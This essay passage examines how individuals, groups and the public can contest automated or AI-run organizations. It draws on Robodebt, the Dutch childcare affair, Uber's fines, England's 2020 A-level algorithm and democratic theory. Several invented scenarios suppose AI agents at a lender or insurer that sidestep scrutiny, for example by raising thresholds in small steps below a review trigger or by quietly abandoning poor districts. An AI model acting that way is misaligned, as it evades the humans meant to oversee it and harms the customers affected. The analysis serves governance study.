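The lender's statistics might even improve. Suppose it used to hear 40 appeals a month and reverse 13 decisions, about a third. If the new threshold brings in 40 more appeals a month, all hopeless, the reversal rate drops to about a sixth. A manager watching that rate would think the agents had become more accurate. Among the appeals, evidence of a harmful rule that the agents apply faithfully would appear only in the unsuccessful ones, and only if someone had recorded what those people were complaining about.

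### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian program to recover welfare payments, shows that an organization can keep applying a rule after repeatedly losing appeals against it. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax office records and divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income she had reported in the fortnights when she claimed benefits, the system treated the difference as income she had hidden.

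This method, income averaging, gives wrong results whenever earnings are uneven. In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned that much while she was unemployed, and the department demands money back.

People could take such a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, though the department made this difficult. Its letters left out why or how a debt had arisen and, for some periods, a contact number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. People who reached the tribunal often won. In March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that averaging was unlawful, and he did so four more times that year.

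The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later counted the tribunal's decisions on debts based on averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases, going back to 2016, the tribunal was not satisfied that the debts were accurate. In another 114 it accepted averaging, but the commission found that the tribunal hadn't considered the relevant law in those cases. The people challenging the method therefore won 79% of the 545 cases.

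The scheme went on regardless, largely because of how the tribunal worked. Its first tier heard cases in private and didn't publish its decisions, while an appeal to the second tier would have made a case public. A person who had just won had no reason to appeal, so only the government could appeal rulings like Carney's, and it chose not to. It could drop one debt, reject the reasoning and keep sending the same letters to everyone else. The next person to receive a letter had no way of knowing that the tribunal had already found the method unlawful.

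The rulings didn't always reach the people in the department who should have acted on them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Publication had more effect. In September 2017 Carney learned by email that his time on the tribunal had ended (the commission found too little evidence to infer that this was part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny). In 2018 he published an article setting out his legal argument. The commission found that the article, together with another tribunal decision, led the Department of Social Services to ask a law firm for advice. In August 2018 the firm agreed with Carney in a draft, but the department never had it finalized and took no action, so unpublished rulings explain only part of the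 failure. The Canberra Times quotes Carney's conclusion that mid-level officials had shared his concerns and their superiors had squashed them.

The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A class action settlement covered the repayment of about 430,000 debts, worth more than A$720 million, the Law Society Journal reports. There were 431 tribunal decisions, or about one for every thousand of these debts.

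According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commission's report described the tribunal and three other watchdogs as not hindering the scheme. The government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, some only in principle. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. The law that created it requires publication of decisions involving significant points of law or policy, and a special panel can now give guidance that other members must take into account. A sealed chapter of the commission's report, which referred individuals for investigation, became public in 2026. By then all the investigations it had recommended were complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

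### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

In the Netherlands, parents lost their appeals over childcare allowances because the courts agreed with the tax office's rule. The office pays parents an allowance toward childcare and expects them to pay part of the cost. Under the rule, if a parent couldn't prove she had paid her whole share, officials reclaimed the entire year's allowance. From 2013 the office used a self-learning risk model to pick out applications for its staff to check.

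Suppose a parent received €10,000 toward childcare costing €12,000, and had receipts for all but €500 of her own €2,000 share. A proportionate response would have been to reclaim a few hundred euros. Under the "all or nothing" rule, she owed the full €10,000. Many families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros because the tax office reclaimed money for several years.

Parents could appeal to a district court and then to the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes. For years the Council held that the law left the tax office no choice, and the district courts generally followed it. An official who had applied the rule correctly therefore had no reason to expect to lose an appeal. Anyone monitoring the results would have seen that the tax office usually won, which is normally a sign of good decisions.

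On 23 October 2019 the Council reversed its position and decided that parents could keep an allowance in proportion to the costs they had paid, and that the tax office had to consider whether its demands were disproportionate. The statute had not changed. By then journalists, members of parliament and the National Ombudsman had spent years drawing attention to the affected families, so the reversal cannot be credited to individual appeals alone.

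The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. It blamed ministers, parliament, the tax office and the administrative courts, and found that the courts had helped sustain a harsh practice that the law did not strictly require. The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year the Council of State published a review of its own cases and acknowledged that it should have changed its approach earlier.

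Parliament has since added a hardship clause to the law. The state offers recognized victims at least €30,000 in compensation, but it was still working through claims in 2025. In February 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more generally, warned in its report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and Justice") that such an injustice could happen again.

Officials and ministers ran both schemes and could have stopped them, so the two affairs are only partly comparable to an AI-run organization, but they show two ways a rule can survive appeals. Australia's department lost appeals and ignored the reasons for the rulings, whereas the Dutch tax office won because the court interpreted the law as the officials did. A more generous appeals process would have saved more Australians from their debts. In the Netherlands, even if everyone affected had appealed, it would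 have achieved little before the Council changed its interpretation.

### When a single appeal can change a rule

Defenders of individual appeals can fairly reply that the appeals in these cases were badly organized. Landau and colleagues argue that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. Carney's rulings support their argument, because he identified the central fault in Robodebt more than two years before the scheme ended. The system had no way to apply his finding to the other cases.

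For that to happen, the reasons for decisions have to be public. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing first-tier rulings that involve significant legal conclusions or affect welfare policy. An AI-run lender could publish its reviewers' reasons without names. It would also have to stop its agents from granting loans before the reviewer rules whenever they predict an unwelcome ruling. Otherwise the lender could keep such reasoning from the public, as the Australian government did by not appealing.

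Rulings also have to bind the organization in later cases. A reasonable objection is that one reviewer may be wrong. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the US Supreme Court declined to hold the federal government to a ruling from a case it had lost against a different person, partly because the government would otherwise have to appeal every defeat and the first court's decision might stop the law from developing. The Dutch affair also gives reason for caution, since the district courts helped keep the harsh rule in place by deferring to the Council of State.

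Binding the lender more tightly than borrowers would meet most of these concerns. If the lender lost on a point about its rules, it would have to appeal to a higher panel within a month or apply the ruling to everyone. If a borrower lost, the next borrower could still raise the same point with new arguments. The lender is a party to every case and can choose which ones to fight, whereas each borrower usually has only one.

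Most of the benefit comes from reopening similar cases. In the invented example, 60 borrowers a year win their appeals because the lender misread their contracts, out of about 3,750 it wrongly refused for that reason. A search of the lender's records could find nearly all of them, even though only 2% had appealed. Insurers and welfare departments can object that such searches take too much staff time. An AI-run lender has less reason to object, because its agents could recheck thousands of contracts overnight. The EU's Platform Work Directive comes close to requiring platforms to reopen similar cases.

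Finally, someone has to examine the pattern of appeals and be responsible for what happens next. Publishing statistics is a start, but the ones American insurers publish are too crude for an outsider to tell which of an insurer's rules is at fault when it loses many appeals. Insurers don't have to break their denials down by type of treatment, and one that reports 0% of denials reversed may have rejected every appeal or received none, as KFF points out.

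ProPublica's *Delayed Cancer Treatment. Missed Medication* used even these figures to find that Ambetter denied prior authorization at a higher rate than any other large insurer on the marketplace. Four former state insurance commissioners who saw the findings said regulators should look into it, but regulators don't have to. KFF notes that the federal government has collected data on denied claims since the 2015 plan year but has so far not used them to oversee insurers.

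The Robodebt commission recommended that officials identify significant rulings and bring them to the attention of senior staff, including the head of the Department of Social Services. It also asked the government to consider a separate body to monitor and audit automated decisions. At an AI-run lender, software could read every ruling and sort thousands of them by cause in an afternoon. But its report has to go to a person who can suspend a rule and who must reply publicly by a deadline. If it goes only to the agents that wrote the rule, the lender's automated process will have the same main weakness as the department's internal reviews.

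All of this works best when the rule conflicts with a higher standard. Averaging was unlawful, so a tribunal that looked at the statute could rule against it. But the lender's 95% threshold may be legal and consistent with its contracts, in which case no reviewer will find against it. The lender could still be required to publish what unsuccessful appellants complained about. In the invented example, the list would show that about 480 people a year had lost because of the new threshold. The lender wouldn't have to lower it, but each of those people would learn that hundreds of others had the same complaint.

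## Challenges brought by groups and the public

The 480 people a year who lose appeals because of the lender's new threshold can't point to an error in their own cases, but together they could challenge the threshold before a regulator, a court or the public. Groups have made organizations abandon whole systems this way, sometimes within days and sometimes after years of litigation.

### What a group can do that one person cannot

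A borrower who suspects that the AI-run lender refuses people because of where they live knows only her own result, which can't prove it. A borrowers' association could ask 400 applicants with similar incomes whether they were refused. Suppose the lender refused 60 of the 100 applicants from her postal code and 90 of the 300 from elsewhere. If the postal code made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million such surveys.

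The comparison can still be sound if, as the lender might argue, people are more likely to answer the survey when they were refused. That would inflate both refusal rates, but not necessarily the ratio between the odds. In the survey, the odds of refusal are 60 to 40 in her postal code and 90 to 210 elsewhere, a ratio of 3.5. If refused applicants answer twice as often as others in both places, both odds double and the ratio stays the same. The survey would mislead if the association had looked harder for refused applicants in her neighborhood. It also can't show why the gap exists. People there may have more debt, for example. But it would give a regulator a good reason to demand the lender's full records.

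In the EU, members can also request their own data under the GDPR and compare what they get. CNA reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped French Uber drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions affecting their work, which eventually led to an official investigation.

A group can also afford challenges that no member could afford alone. If a formula overcharges each borrower by €600 a year, none of them will spend €50,000 on a lawsuit, but 2,000 borrowers together lose €1.2 million a year. A lender can also end one borrower's case by giving her what she wants, but an association that wants the rule changed has much less reason to accept an offer that settles only her case.

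### Legal routes for a group

Several laws let one body or a few people act for many.

| Route | Who brings it | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 80(1) | A non-profit body that people have authorized to act for them | A complaint to a data protection authority or a lawsuit; compensation where national law allows it | Each person has to sign up |
| GDPR, Article 80(2) | A non-profit body acting on its own initiative | A complaint or a lawsuit, but not compensation | Available only in member states that have chosen to allow it |
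| EU representative action | An approved body acting for consumers | A court order to stop a practice; compensation | Excludes people who deal with the company as part of their work |
| US class action | A few members of a group, on behalf of all of them | Compensation; an order to change a practice | A court must find that the claims have enough in common, and arbitration clauses often prevent it |
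| Complaint to a regulator | Anyone affected, or a body acting for them | An investigation, a fine, an order to change | The regulator decides how far to take it |

The lender's mortgage customers could use an EU representative action, which covers breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. Uber drivers could not, because they use the app for work rather than as consumers. In the United States, a company can often avoid class actions by requiring each customer, by contract, to take disputes to private arbitration individually. An AI-run business that did this would face every challenge one person at a time.

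All these routes require the organization to have broken a law. To change a threshold that is strict but lawful, a group has to persuade the owners, the public or lawmakers.

### The Uber drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for deactivating accounts without a human assessment. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions that disconnected them from the platform. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record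 breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

Other drivers, with support from a British drivers' union, sued Uber in Amsterdam. In April 2023 the appeal court ruled largely in their favor. It treated deactivations for suspected fraud as automated decisions, because the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. It also held that drivers were entitled to information about the systems that allocate rides and set fares. Uber did not fully comply. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that by October a court had ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties to two drivers it had dismissed, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

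The French complaint led to three Dutch fines. In December 2023 the authority fined Uber €10 million for giving poor information about matters such as how long it stored drivers' data, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker. In July 2024 it fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' personal details to the United States without adequate protection, a decision made public that August (Corder, 2024, *Uber slapped with $324 million fine for sharing drivers’ personal details*). Neither of these two fines concerned the decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts.

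The authority addressed those decisions in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 13, which requires a company to tell people how it uses their data. Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It had also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, the authority found, permanently removed some of them.

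### Uber's defense and what changed

Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the authority examined policies "discontinued years ago" and that drivers now get human reviews and a chance to appeal. According to CNA, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. But *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would suggest it once did.

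Uber argued that the fine was disproportionate, citing the 126 drivers in Europe who lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that the authority has not published a total either, so outsiders can't judge how many drivers the practice harmed. The authority based the fine on Uber's size. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the legal maximum.

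Uber had appealed by early November 2026, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), and it is still contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines. It may well end up paying less. PPC Land cites an analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

The Dutch authority accepts that Uber has stopped the practice. Uber appears to have done so years before the fine, so the fine can't have caused the change. The complaint, the investigation and the lawsuits may have contributed, but Uber could also have had its own reasons. The drivers have gained little directly, because the fine goes to the state. PersonalData.io is therefore preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. A driver who lost her account in 2018 would have waited eight years for a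 regulator to say that Uber had broken the law.

The August fine also left Uber's rules about drivers in place. As PPC Land points out, the GDPR does not forbid companies from scoring or deactivating drivers. Uber can keep the same minimum rating as long as a person really considers each case before removing anyone. The fine did not concern how Uber sets pay or allocates work. The Amsterdam appeal court considered those systems, but it gave drivers only a right to information about them, without any say over them.

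Uber's appeal may at least clarify what counts as a human decision. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), regulators and courts are expected to look to it for guidance on when a system only flags a case for a person and when its recommendation is effectively the decision. A similar complaint against an AI-run lender could force its owners to employ human reviewers, but not to lower the threshold.

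### A study of 43 disputes

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) compared 43 disputes over AI to see whether other groups have done better. They found 87 candidates by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", and by adding cases from news coverage and two earlier academic studies. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organization, excluded manifestos and general online debate, and stopped adding cases when they were learning nothing new from them. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The coder and checkers disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found more evidence, and settled these by discussion.

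Pi and colleagues coded 43 cases and found that individuals acted without a group or a regulator in only two. They also found six ways organizations respond to a challenge.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argued that only the employers who used it made hiring decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | Cruise, a robotaxi company, left out of its first report to regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian |
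| Restrict who can challenge, and where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
| Defend the algorithm | Officials in Arkansas called a tool that cut disabled people's home care "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Withhold information | A Houston school district used trade secrecy to keep teachers from examining the model that rated them |
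| Make small concessions and delay | Arkansas gave individual plaintiffs exceptions while resisting changes to the algorithm |

When challenged, an AI-run organization might first try to deny responsibility for what its AI agents did. Air Canada tried a version of this after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. If a company could disown its agents, customers of an AI-run lender would have nobody to challenge.

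Arkansas's concessions show the difference between correcting an error and changing a rule. The state could restore one plaintiff's care hours and keep using the tool for everyone else. It replaced the tool only after a federal court had found a breach of due process and a state court had invalidated the algorithm in a separate lawsuit.

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affect how a dispute ends:

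- whether the challengers can trace a concrete harm to a particular organization
- whether they form a coalition that the public notices
- what giving way would cost the organization, and whether it has an alternative ready
- whether anyone can enforce a ruling
- whether the challengers frame the problem in a way that opens a legal or political route

They argue that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion, because American courts could enforce copyright law against it. European regulators fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million over its use of people's data, but the company has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in the EU. It could be just as hard to enforce the law against an AI-run lender that had no staff or premises in the countries where it lent.

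These comparisons are plausible, but the study can't show how much each factor matters. The researchers already knew how each dispute had turned out when they judged the factors, and in most cases several factors changed together.

### How often groups changed the system

Organizations abandoned the system or feature in 16 of the 43 disputes, according to a tally of the study's coding, which allows several outcomes per case. Laws, policies or services changed in 15. People received compensation in 6 and got back what they had lost in 5, and organizations repaired the system in 5. Six disputes produced only symbolic changes or none, and 16 were at least partly unresolved.

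In 26 disputes, the organization dropped a system or the challenge led to wider change, but only 7 disputes brought compensation or restitution. Individual appeals against health insurers, by contrast, help particular patients but usually leave the insurer's rules unchanged.

The 60% success rate in the 26 cases is not a reliable estimate of how often groups win overall. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, which they acknowledge favor high-profile disputes. A group whose complaint was ignored by both the press and the company would probably not appear. They also drew cases from two earlier studies, one of which was about institutions that had decided to discontinue algorithms, and this must have raised the number of abandoned systems. Some of the coding is also generous. A lawsuit over McDonald's time-tracking software is counted as having brought compensation, although the proceedings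 are still under way according to the case description.

### Fourteen years in Idaho

Two disputes over government algorithms took very different lengths of time to produce a result. In 2012 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Idaho's health department over a formula that set budgets for the care of people with disabilities. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for about 4,000 people. The state claimed that its formula was a trade secret, so at first the plaintiffs could not say what was wrong with it.

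They argued instead that the state had denied them due process, because nobody can contest a cut without knowing how officials calculated it. This argument gave them access to the formula, and they found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records as unreliable and built the formula on the rest. One person appealing her own budget would have been very unlikely to discover this, and correcting her budget would have left the formula in use. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula violated due process.

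In a settlement the following year, Idaho agreed to replace the tool and improve people's appeal rights, but for years it failed to do so. In March 2025 a court held the department in civil contempt and appointed a special master, an official who supervises compliance for the court. Pi and colleagues report that the changes were still incomplete in 2026, fourteen years after the lawsuit began. They conclude that challengers should plan separately for enforcement. An AI-run lender could rewrite its software overnight, so it would have less excuse for delay, but a group would still need access to the system to check that the lender had made the changes.

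### Four days in England

In 2020 the British government canceled A-levels, the school-leaving exams that largely determine university admission in England, because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. To prevent inflated grades, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. An excellent student at a school with poor past results could therefore get a lower grade than her teachers had estimated. For very small classes the algorithm relied more on the teachers' estimates, which favored private schools.

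The results came out on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades, and students from state schools were affected most. Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students protested and threatened legal action, and on 17 August the government withdrew the algorithm's grades and gave students their teachers' grades instead.

A student who appealed alone could have argued that Ofqual had used the wrong data about her school, but that appeal could not settle her real complaint, which was that her school's past results should not decide her grade. The protesters won on this point without having to prove that any particular grade was wrong.

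Their success depended on unusual circumstances. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' estimates. University places were at stake within days, the government could not plausibly blame anyone else, and it already had a full set of alternative grades. Public pressure got the bad rule removed quickly but left no time to design a good replacement. Teachers had graded generously, so the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and some universities had more qualified students than places.

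Applicants to an AI-run lender are closer to Idaho's position. The lender refuses them one at a time, in private, and they don't know one another. It also has no second set of decisions on file. A regulator could improve their chances of a successful challenge by requiring the lender to publish refusal rates by area and income, and to tell people when it changes its threshold.

### The case for public contestability

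Groups such as the English students had to improvise. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that AI companies and lawmakers should give the public built-in ways to challenge decisions collectively. The paper is about companies that develop and deploy AI, but much of its argument also applies to companies run by AI.

They start from the premise that people disagree about what the public interest requires, so a company can't simply look it up. Some companies collect the public's preferences, for example by polling users, but a majority may not notice a threat that falls mainly on a minority. Others bring people together to deliberate. Meta has tried citizens' assemblies, and Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. Deliberation can help participants understand one another's situations, but Maas's objection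 to voluntary participation applies here too. The company still controls the process, so inconvenient objections may never reach the agenda.

Contestation lets people raise objections that the company did not ask for. Because people may challenge the result, the company also has a reason to consider their interests in advance. Cohen and Suzor don't want contestation to replace participation, and they accept that systems should differ in which publics they are open to and to what degree.

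Three conditions have been proposed for public contestability. People must be able to organize, which takes money and expertise as well as a legal route for collective claims. Power must be divided so that whoever makes a decision doesn't also control the challenge to it. And the public needs information from sources the company doesn't control, such as independent audits.

The lender would fail the second condition if its agents wrote the credit rules, answered complaints, kept the records and chose the auditor. Splitting these tasks among several agents would not help if the same owners could reprogram all of them. The lender could meet the condition by giving an outside body control of the records and letting a regulator appoint the auditor.

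Cohen and Suzor's argument is theoretical, and they don't test whether their conditions lead to better decisions. The study by Pi and colleagues gives the argument some support, because secrecy and weak enforcement hindered challengers in several of the disputes. It also suggests that organizing alone is not enough. Google employees have protested since 2021 against a cloud computing contract with Israel, but the contract bars the company from withdrawing its services.

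### Challenges before a system goes into use

The Uber drivers and English students could only react to decisions the systems had already made about them. In a 2021 article on explainable AI, the researchers Perry Keller and Archie Drake argued for involving the public earlier. They objected that the bodies setting standards for such systems were largely closed to the public, and argued that people should be able to contest the standards themselves. If experts have already settled what counts as an adequate explanation or an acceptable error rate, anyone who later challenges a decision has to argue by those standards.

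Early challenges also have practical advantages, because nobody has yet lost a benefit or a home and the organization has invested less in the system. Before Missouri's health department began using a new algorithm to decide who qualified for Medicaid services, it published the algorithm. The state delayed the launch after legal aid groups and a formal audit found systematic errors. It had switched to the algorithm by October 2024, and people lost coverage less often than early projections had suggested, though legal aid lawyers were still helping some of those who did.

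But people find it harder to organize against harm that has not happened. Pi and colleagues suggest that demands to withdraw a system tend to fail when the harm is in the future and withdrawal would threaten the organization's main interests. They recommend that challengers first gather evidence and secure procedural safeguards. Their cases include exceptions, such as New Zealand dropping a plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse and Apple dropping a plan to scan users' photos for images of child sexual abuse. Both had other ways to pursue their aims, whereas the AI-run lender would probably see its credit model as central to its business.

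A review before launch, like participation in design, would miss any rules that an AI-run lender's agents wrote later. To cover those rules, the lender would have to treat a major rule change as a new launch, for example by publishing the proposed threshold 30 days ahead with an estimate of how many more people the lender would refuse. Someone other than the agents would have to define "major", or the agents could raise the threshold from 90% to 95% in ten small steps without triggering a review.

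### Whether groups speak for the people affected

Organized groups may not represent the people they claim to act for. In 2019 a coalition of 26 organizations persuaded San Francisco to ban its government from using facial recognition. In March 2024 the city's voters passed a measure that weakened oversight by letting the police adopt surveillance tools and seek approval up to a year later. The coalition evidently did not speak for a majority of voters, though that majority may not represent the people whom the software is most likely to misidentify.

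A group's successful challenge can also harm people with less influence. Health New Zealand used a tool that ranked patients for surgery partly by ethnicity, to offset existing inequalities. Critics called it discriminatory, and in 2024 the agency announced that it would stop using the tool, although a review had found it ethically justifiable. Patients whom the tool would have moved up the list lost that priority.

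A borrowers' association at the lender would consist mainly of people who already had loans. If the lender lowered its threshold to 80%, it would lose more money on defaults and might raise everyone's rates to cover them. Existing borrowers might therefore prefer the stricter threshold. The applicants it excludes would have no association and might not know that others were in the same position.

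Legal rules can reduce the problem. Under Article 80(1), the French drivers had to authorize the Ligue des droits de l'Homme to act for them, and a judge has to approve any settlement of an American class action. A forum could also require a group to disclose its members and funding, and could invite other people to respond. People who don't know that a rule affects them would still go unheard.

The objection is weaker when a group claims that an organization is breaking the law. Uber owed its drivers human review whether one complained or 170 did, and a finding in their favor did not harm the other drivers. The objection is much stronger when a group proposes a new rule that would help some people and harm others. A borrowers' association could properly ask a regulator to investigate the lender's threshold, but its members should not decide the new threshold alone.

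## Whether contestation keeps an organization's course under human direction

Even if a borrowers' association convinces a regulator that the lender's threshold is too strict, someone still has to write a new one. If AI agents write it and people can only object, people have editorial but not authorial control over the lender. Pettit set out this distinction in *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000) and explained it in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) through two mistakes a government can make. It can overlook a policy that commonly accepted reasons would support, which he calls a false negative. It can also adopt a policy that those reasons don't support, which he calls a false positive, typically because a majority or a group of insiders has put its own interests first.

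Candidates in elections compete to find policies worth adopting, which guards against missing good ones. Contestation guards against adopting bad ones, since anyone who thinks a policy serves a special interest can challenge it and try to have it amended or rejected. The people act together in elections, but they challenge policies separately, as individuals and groups.

Customers have never controlled the rules of an ordinary company, but people write those rules, and a manager who writes a harsh one may have to defend it to colleagues, journalists or her own family. In an AI-run organization, agents write most of the rules, so the only human contributions may be the owners' first instruction and the objections of people who get hurt. Those objections can get a bad rule removed, but they can't add a good one that no agent proposed. For example, if the lender's agents never propose letting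 borrowers pause their payments after losing a job, borrowers have no rule on the subject to challenge.

### The case that editing is enough

Pettit describes three forms of control that newspaper editors have. They have interventional control when they reject or change an article, and inhibitory control when writers leave something out because they anticipate the editors' reaction. They have virtual control over every article they print unchanged, because they could have stopped it. He thinks ordinary people can have all three forms of control over a government if they have effective ways to challenge it.

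Inhibitory control could be especially strong over AI agents, because they can study every past ruling and test thousands of draft rules against those rulings. Suppose a harsh rule would earn the lender €2 million if it survived and cost €5 million in refunds if a forum struck it out. Agents that maximize expected profit will adopt the rule only if *p*, the chance that the forum strikes it out, satisfies 2(1 − *p*) > 5*p*, so *p* must be below 2/7, or about 29%. A forum that would strike out only 30% of such rules would therefore deter all of them, provided the agents estimated that chance correctly.

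Editors also act in advance by issuing guidelines and asking writers to consult them when in doubt. Pettit compares this to regulations that rule out abuses before anyone has to complain. He accepts that it blurs the line between editor and author, since an editor who negotiates over a text may become something like a co-author. Similarly, if a forum explained to the lender's agents why it had rejected three drafts, it would have a considerable part in writing the fourth.

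The idea has a long history. In the Roman republic, as the Greek historian Polybius described it, the consuls took the initiative, but they needed the senate's support and the tribunes could veto their actions. James Harrington, a 17th-century English republican, wanted a small senate to propose laws and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them. He compared this to two girls sharing a cake, where one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. The second girl does none of the cutting, but her right to choose gives the first a good reason to cut evenly.

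The comparison shows why a power to reject can be nearly as good as a power to write, but the argument assumes that the girl who chooses can see the whole cake.

### McCormick's and Shapiro's objections

John McCormick shares Pettit's ideal of non-domination but thinks the institutions Pettit proposes can't achieve it. According to *Non-domination and Political Institutions*, which compares republican theories of democracy, McCormick objects that contestation is indirect and reactive. Citizens respond to what a government has already done, and they succeed only if the judges and other specialists who hear complaints agree with them. McCormick calls Pettit's trust in such specialists "senatorial", because Roman and later defenders of senates also considered the people too fickle and uninformed to decide. Richard Bellamy, another republican critic, points out that judges and central bankers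 often settle their own disagreements by majority vote, which suggests they are no more neutral than politicians.

Specialists might have even more power over challenges to an AI-run organization. Few people would understand how its agents turn a general instruction into thousands of rules, and many of those who did would probably have learned it by working for similar organizations.

Ian Shapiro is more worried about who uses the right to challenge. In *Sobre la no-dominación* (2012), the Spanish version of his essay "On Non-Domination", he discusses Pettit's proposal that people who lose in the legislature should be able to "edit" a law when officials apply it. After the 2008 financial crisis, American investment banks failed to stop new regulation, but they got Congress to leave many of the most contentious details for regulators to define later. Shapiro asked a partner at one of the largest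 banks whether it would now stop trading on its own account. The partner said it would take five years to find out whether the banks could get rid of that part of the rules, and he was optimistic that they could.

Shapiro also argues that each additional veto power protects the status quo and the people with enough money to outlast their opponents. Movements that mobilize against a government do not always help the vulnerable either, and he cites the Tea Party, which fought President Obama's health insurance reform. LSE's *Book Review* (2016) of Shapiro's later book on domination reports his claim that judges usually endorse the values of dominant groups, so people overestimate how well courts protect minorities.

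Pettit has replies to these objections. He can accept that contestation is reactive because he relies on elections to initiate policy. His *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) argues that some decisions go better when elected politicians don't control them, because their electoral interests get in the way of good deliberation. He considers this compatible with democracy as long as democracy means contestation as well as elections. His *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025) similarly defines democracy by its goal of empowering ordinary people and not by elections alone. Pettit's *Dispersing Power within the State* rejects both the claim that dividing power deprives the people of democratic control and the claim that it creates so many veto points that government can't function. His *On the People's Terms* argues that contestation also has a slow effect beyond its individual victories,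 because governments that must keep justifying themselves come to accept norms that rule out whole classes of policy.

These replies work much better for a state than for an AI-run lender. Citizens don't rely on contestation alone, because they can vote out the government that wrote a bad law, but nobody elects the lender's agents. If the people affected have only editorial control, McCormick's complaint that they are always reacting becomes serious.

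Shapiro's point about the status quo is harder to apply. A veto over new rules would protect borrowers who did well under the old ones, which could be valuable when agents can rewrite their rules every night. But it would not help people the old rules excluded.

Influencing an organization is also different from directing it. For Pettit, people control a result only if they affect it and push it in a direction they want. *Non-domination and Political Institutions* illustrates this with his example of a citizen who tries to direct traffic at a busy junction. Some drivers obey and others don't, so he changes what happens without controlling it. In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba argues that Pettit's own institutions leave citizens in a similar position, because legislators hold offices that let them set a direction and ordinary citizens don't. Borrowers who won a thousand appeals a year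 on unrelated grounds would similarly influence the lender without controlling it.

### An insurer that leaves without refusing anyone

An organization can change a great deal without giving anyone grounds to challenge it, as an invented example shows. AI agents run an insurer with a million home insurance customers, 50,000 of them in a region's poor districts. The owners have told the agents to earn a steady profit. Anyone whose application or claim the agents refuse gets prompt notice and clear reasons, and on appeal a human reviewer corrects every mistake within a week.

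The agents find that the insurer earns less per customer in the poor districts, so they move advertising elsewhere and let contracts with local brokers lapse. In a normal year, about 12% of a home insurer's customers leave, mostly because they move. The agents used to replace all of them, but in the poor districts they now replace only a third. Without the agents canceling any policies, the number of customers there falls by 8% a year, from 50,000 to about 21,700 after ten years (50,000 × 0.92¹⁰).

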